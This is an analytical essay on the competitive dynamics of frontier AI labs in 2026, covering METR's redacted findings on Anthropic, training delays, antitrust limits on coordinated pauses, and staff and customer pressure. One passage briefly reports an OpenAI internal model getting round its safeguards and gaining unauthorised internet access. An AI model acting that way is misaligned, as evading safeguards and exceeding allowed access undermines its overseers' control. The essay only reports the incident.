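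METR found that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no serious bottleneck ahead. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing these findings, although they were uncomfortable for a company that was asking everyone to slow down.

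Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found particularly informative for its conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

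Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded, "We redacted a lot." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. The concern is real, because publishing what has doubled the speed of research helps rivals to race, whereas publishing how to make a biological weapon filter helps them to become safer. But the same defence supports withholding the evidence a company would most like to keep to itself, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

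The embedded team has better terms because Anthropic can redact the team's reports only in categories defined in advance. The first reports will show how narrow those categories are in practice.

Even a heavily redacted report can put pressure on a company. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the redacted report alongside Anthropic's RSP and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. When xAI and OpenAI interpreted their own frameworks in their own favour, outsiders had mostly public documents to argue from. METR, however, had seen Anthropic's internal data, and one of its researchers could contest the company's reading.

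### Anthropic's delay and its cost

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the new model for research meant to make future models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

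The delay probably sets Anthropic back somewhat, though nobody outside the company can measure by how much. If progress is twice as fast as a year ago, stopping all research for six weeks would now lose as much progress as a three-month stop would have then. But Anthropic has not stopped all research. It can keep improving models it has already pretrained and use the time to prepare a better training run.

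The 14-day wait seems less disruptive. If all three unreleased models that METR described had triggered it, the newest model would have been unavailable for 42 of roughly 120 days. Researchers could still have used its predecessor on those days, so they would have lost only the improvement from one model to the next.

Amodei wants the law to go much further. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he proposes making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. He also wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and be able to block their training or release. METR observed a new model about every 40 days. If each one counted as much more capable, a 60-day wait would mean that a developer always did its research with a model at least one behind its newest. That would slow development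 seriously, and Anthropic has not imposed such a wait on itself.

### How rivals have responded

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They also call for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new threshold. They did not announce a matching delay or a waiting period.

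They did say that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The pause may well have hurt OpenAI's competitive position more than Anthropic's wait hurt its own, but it can't have been a response to a delay announced two months later. Business Standard reports that it followed an incident in which an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Most firms would stop after an accident like that, and Anthropic had done the same in the summer. Anthropic's November delay is stricter because nothing had forced it.

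In November OpenAI began publishing its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though Anthropic had not asked it to. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower figures are better. OpenAI considers the figures sensitive but hopes they will become a shared measure of progress, on which companies could base common limits. Amodei welcomed this. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check, and they are hard to compare between companies.

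The two companies still disagree about who should enforce any limits. In June, OpenAI was the company that insisted on government involvement. Now Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared standards. OpenAI's essay leaves open who would verify those standards and what would happen to a company that broke them.

No rival had publicly matched the November delay by the first week of December. It is too early to conclude that none will, since deciding to postpone a training run might take a company weeks. Google, Meta and xAI could also use the six weeks to gain ground, and outsiders would find out only when the next models appeared.

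### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law lets a company slow its training alone, and it lets several companies slow down at the same time if they have not agreed with each other to do so. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. They generally may not agree among themselves to produce less, and an agreement to train models more slowly could count as that.

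A safety motive does not reliably protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Courts tend to be more lenient about technical safety standards, so AI developers could probably agree on a common test for dangerous abilities with less legal risk than on a common limit to the pace of development.

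Antitrust law is a particular problem for conditional commitments. "We will pause if you do" is an offer, and if a rival accepts it, the two companies have made the kind of agreement that the law restricts. Unless the government permits such agreements, companies can only restrain themselves unconditionally, which gives rivals less reason to join.

Amodei has said that companies cannot coordinate on pace without an antitrust exemption. Altman answered in September that they need not wait for an exemption or a law to start earning the public's trust. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei was describing joint limits and Altman was describing what each company can do by itself, such as admitting evaluators. OpenAI evidently took the legal risk seriously too, since Infobae, citing *Wired*, reports that the company had asked legislators whether a coordinated pause would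 break the law.

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but this does not solve the problem, because a voluntary document gives them no exemption, even with a president's signature.

### Anthropic's example or shared pressure?

Anthropic's example best explains the wording and timing of Altman's promise. The Hugging Face incident explains why OpenAI had to offer the public something, but that could have been more testing, a new safety committee or a longer report. Instead, Altman promised the same unusual thing as Anthropic on the same day. METR may also deserve some credit, as it did for the first frameworks, because it worked with both companies and has its own ideas about what evaluators need.

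OpenAI's later actions owe more to other pressures. Before Amodei's pledge, it had already let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spend six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. When it announced the November programme, it linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. California sued OpenAI over the attack that same week, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure had forced the company to act.

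The incident also influenced Anthropic. Amodei names it as one of two things that convinced him to slow down, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. The stricter group and the outsiders were therefore partly reacting to the same event, but Anthropic's pledge may still have shaped OpenAI's response, much as Szilard's proposal shaped the physicists' secrecy once war had begun.

The White House is the more direct cause of Google, Meta and xAI's duty to hire outside auditors. All three took on that duty when they signed the accord, and they accepted the same deadline on the same day. The influence of Anthropic's example would be hard to detect unless one of them gives its auditor employee-like access, which the accord does not require.

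Altman's promise affected how people judged OpenAI's offer even after the company fell short of it. Giving four respected organisations access to unreleased models would have looked generous in June, but in November critics could quote Altman to show that he had promised more. Apollo's four months end in the spring of 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide whether to widen its assessors' access. If it does so after the lawsuit and the headlines have faded, Anthropic's example will be a more plausible explanation for the change than it is now.

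## What staff, customers and the public reward

Without another scandal, OpenAI's executives will need some other reason to widen its assessors' access in 2027. In Anthropic's account of the race to the top, rivals copy the safer company to win back the engineers, customers and investors who prefer it. Without that pressure, rivals may not follow. Derenoncourt and Weil found that when five large American retailers raised their minimum wages, pay at other local employers hardly changed.

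### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. But it is plausible, because few people can train a frontier model and a company that keeps losing them will want to know why.

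Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may not mean what they tell companies. A candidate who wants to work at Anthropic has to seem a good cultural fit, so they may praise a practice whatever they think of it and repeat the praise to other companies. Suppose 100 people turn down a rival and 40 of them mention outside evaluators, but only 10 would have joined if the rival had let evaluators in. The rival would overestimate the reward fourfold. It might still adopt the practice, which could be good for safety, but it might drop it when hiring hardly improved.

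### Where researchers go, and why

Anthropic attracts and keeps staff unusually well. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, and almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. If these ratios compare numbers of people rather than rates, some of the gap may come from company size. For example, if a company with 5,000 engineers and one with 1,000 each lost 1% of their engineers to the other, 50 people would move one way and 10 the other.

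More recently, Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7.

Fast growth inflates that ratio because it requires many hires. Zeki puts average growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% a year for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic would lose about 7 people a year for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21, so growth explains only part of Anthropic's lead.

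It is much less clear that safety explains the rest. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Zeki's researchers also suspected that DeepMind's tighter limits on publishing played a part. Meta attracted nearly as many of those who left as Anthropic did, although its safety framework covers far fewer dangers. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 provides a rough test, because new recruits can no longer get shares before it. If DeepMind's researchers keep moving to Anthropic at the same rate, the chance to own shares early will look less important.

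### Protest inside the other companies

Staff can also press a company without leaving it. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on the letter asking Google and OpenAI to adopt Anthropic's two limits on military use. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies still made their agreements with the Pentagon.

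OpenAI's employees had far more effect in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and the attempt to remove him failed. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its staff, but it can keep operating when a few hundred employees are unhappy but stay.

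*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, was the largest and mildest staff protest of 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's count of signatories from the evening of 28 July, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn.

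| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. But OpenAI and Google together supplied 549 signatures, slightly more than Anthropic, so worried staff are concentrated at Anthropic but many work at the other two companies.

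Signing may have been easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names. Signatories also meant different things by signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

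### When the most worried people leave

If the safest company attracts the people most worried about safety, it takes them from companies that may need them more. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer. One was Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling AI smarter than humans and later moved to Anthropic. OpenAI closed the team the week he left. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, but he left Anthropic within six months.

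In Granovetter's terms, OpenAI was losing people with low thresholds, whose objections might have encouraged others to object. But Leike said that before he resigned, his team had been struggling to get computing power. People like him may leave because they have already failed to persuade the company, in which case their departure reduces internal pressure less than it seems.

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, compared the two companies when he resigned in September 2026. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he said many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, gathering worried people in one company leaves fewer of them at its rivals, and those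 at Anthropic treat their worry as a reason to hurry. He is only one witness, though, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July statement.

In October OpenAI dismissed three of its best-known safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face attack, which was his job. All three had recently expressed alarm in public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

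OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell who is right, and its remaining staff may not know which conversations could get them fired. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, fear of being fired would make its employees less useful to the assessors it let in a month later.

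Anthropic loses worried staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February and suggested that the company struggled to let its values govern its actions. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. When Coxon left, senior people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of his warning. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) considers this public agreement new. Evan Hubinger, one of the senior people who agreed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he thinks the risk from present models is low.

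Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. His move shows that a researcher can still influence a company after leaving it, since METR now has people inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI.

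Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wants many more safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepts that insiders have more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough. If only the most worried staff leave, less worried people will build the next models. His plan works better if enough people leave to slow the companies down, or if those who leave achieve more elsewhere. It also conflicts with the race to the top, because a researcher who follows it turns down Anthropic along with every other frontier company.

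### Customers after the military dispute

Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, the day after the government punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day.

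Some of this had begun before Hegseth set his deadline. Sensor Tower ranked Claude 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January, and Claude had apparently reached the twenties by 22 February. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market had also fallen, from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January.

Claude's gains among paying customers lasted at least until the summer. About 75% more people were paying for Claude in June than in January, according to an analysis of card payments by 28 million American consumers reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). But Anthropic also advertised during the Super Bowl and launched new products that winter. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) credits these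 as well as the dispute, and nobody can tell how many new subscribers came from each.

The gains were also small compared with ChatGPT's user base. In three successive rounds of a survey by the research group Epoch AI, the share of people using Claude was 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that even 10 million weekly users would be about 1% of ChatGPT's total, and calls the boycott a rounding error in OpenAI's business.

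Customers may reward a company for a public stand, at least when its main rival takes the other side the same evening. They may be less likely to reward a more secure data centre or a slower training run, which they can't see and which mostly protect other people. A good test would offer people the same chatbot with and without an outside safety audit, at different prices, and record which they bought.

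### What opinions and share prices can tell a company

Telling a pollster that AI is developing too fast requires no sacrifice. A customer who acts on that view might have to accept a weaker chatbot, and cancelling one subscription would not slow AI development. Customers who want slower AI therefore face a social dilemma, and can sincerely hold that opinion while paying for the most capable model.

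Votes are also a poor guide to public opinion on AI, because candidates differ on taxes, immigration and much else. Suppose 60% of voters want slower AI but only 3% would change their vote over it. A politician will think mainly about the 3%, and about any voters or donors who would move the other way. Max Tegmark told Axios that he saw signs of support for regulation in both parties, but the cause was evidence that chatbots had harmed children and teenagers. A company that prevents a disaster has no such visible harm to point to.

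Anthropic listed successfully, and its shares rose when it announced the training delay, so restraint has at least not scared investors away. But they were also buying into one of the fastest-growing companies in the industry, and they might not accept a delay that let a rival take its customers.

### Did safety-minded founders speed up the race?

Some critics think all these rewards matter less than the harm Anthropic's founders did by making AI advance faster. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic published evidence that language models improve predictably with more size, data and computing power. He had also helped develop the training method, based on human feedback, that later made ChatGPT useful to the public. The critics say this work showed competitors where to invest, and that Anthropic then became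 another well-funded competitor.

Defenders reply that someone else would soon have built large language models. Critics answer that Google invented the design behind these models but held back until ChatGPT appeared. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, argues that its founders would have raised the money without him. Other defenders say that if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field, it would have advanced slightly more slowly under people who cared less about the danger. Staying out would have been a bad trade if it delayed AI by a few months, but a much better one if it gave governments and researchers several years that they used well.

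The charge is strongest for the OpenAI years, when few companies were trying to build such models. After ChatGPT, Google and Meta had reasons to invest heavily whatever Anthropic did. But the charge still partly applies because of Anthropic's success in hiring. A company that attracts excellent researchers with its safety practices can put many of them to work on more capable models, as Anthropic did with Coxon. A rival that loses such people has reason to copy the practices, but also to speed up its own work.

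Most of the people who can describe these effects first-hand have a personal stake in them. Amodei published his account of the race to the top in the month Anthropic listed its shares, which made many of its employees rich, as CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes. Bengio hopes to recruit people for LawZero, his non-profit. The dismissed researchers want to protect their reputations, and OpenAI is defending itself in court.

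Statements by current and former staff deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's own interests or are easy to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eight who left OpenAI by 2024, said he gave up shares in the company so that he could criticise it. Hubinger's estimate seems to go against his interests, since he works for a company about to sell shares, though people who suspect Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules would disagree. A recruiter at a rival company would be the best witness to whether standards spread through recruitment, because they have no reason to flatter Anthropic and could say which practices candidates mentioned and what the rival changed afterwards.
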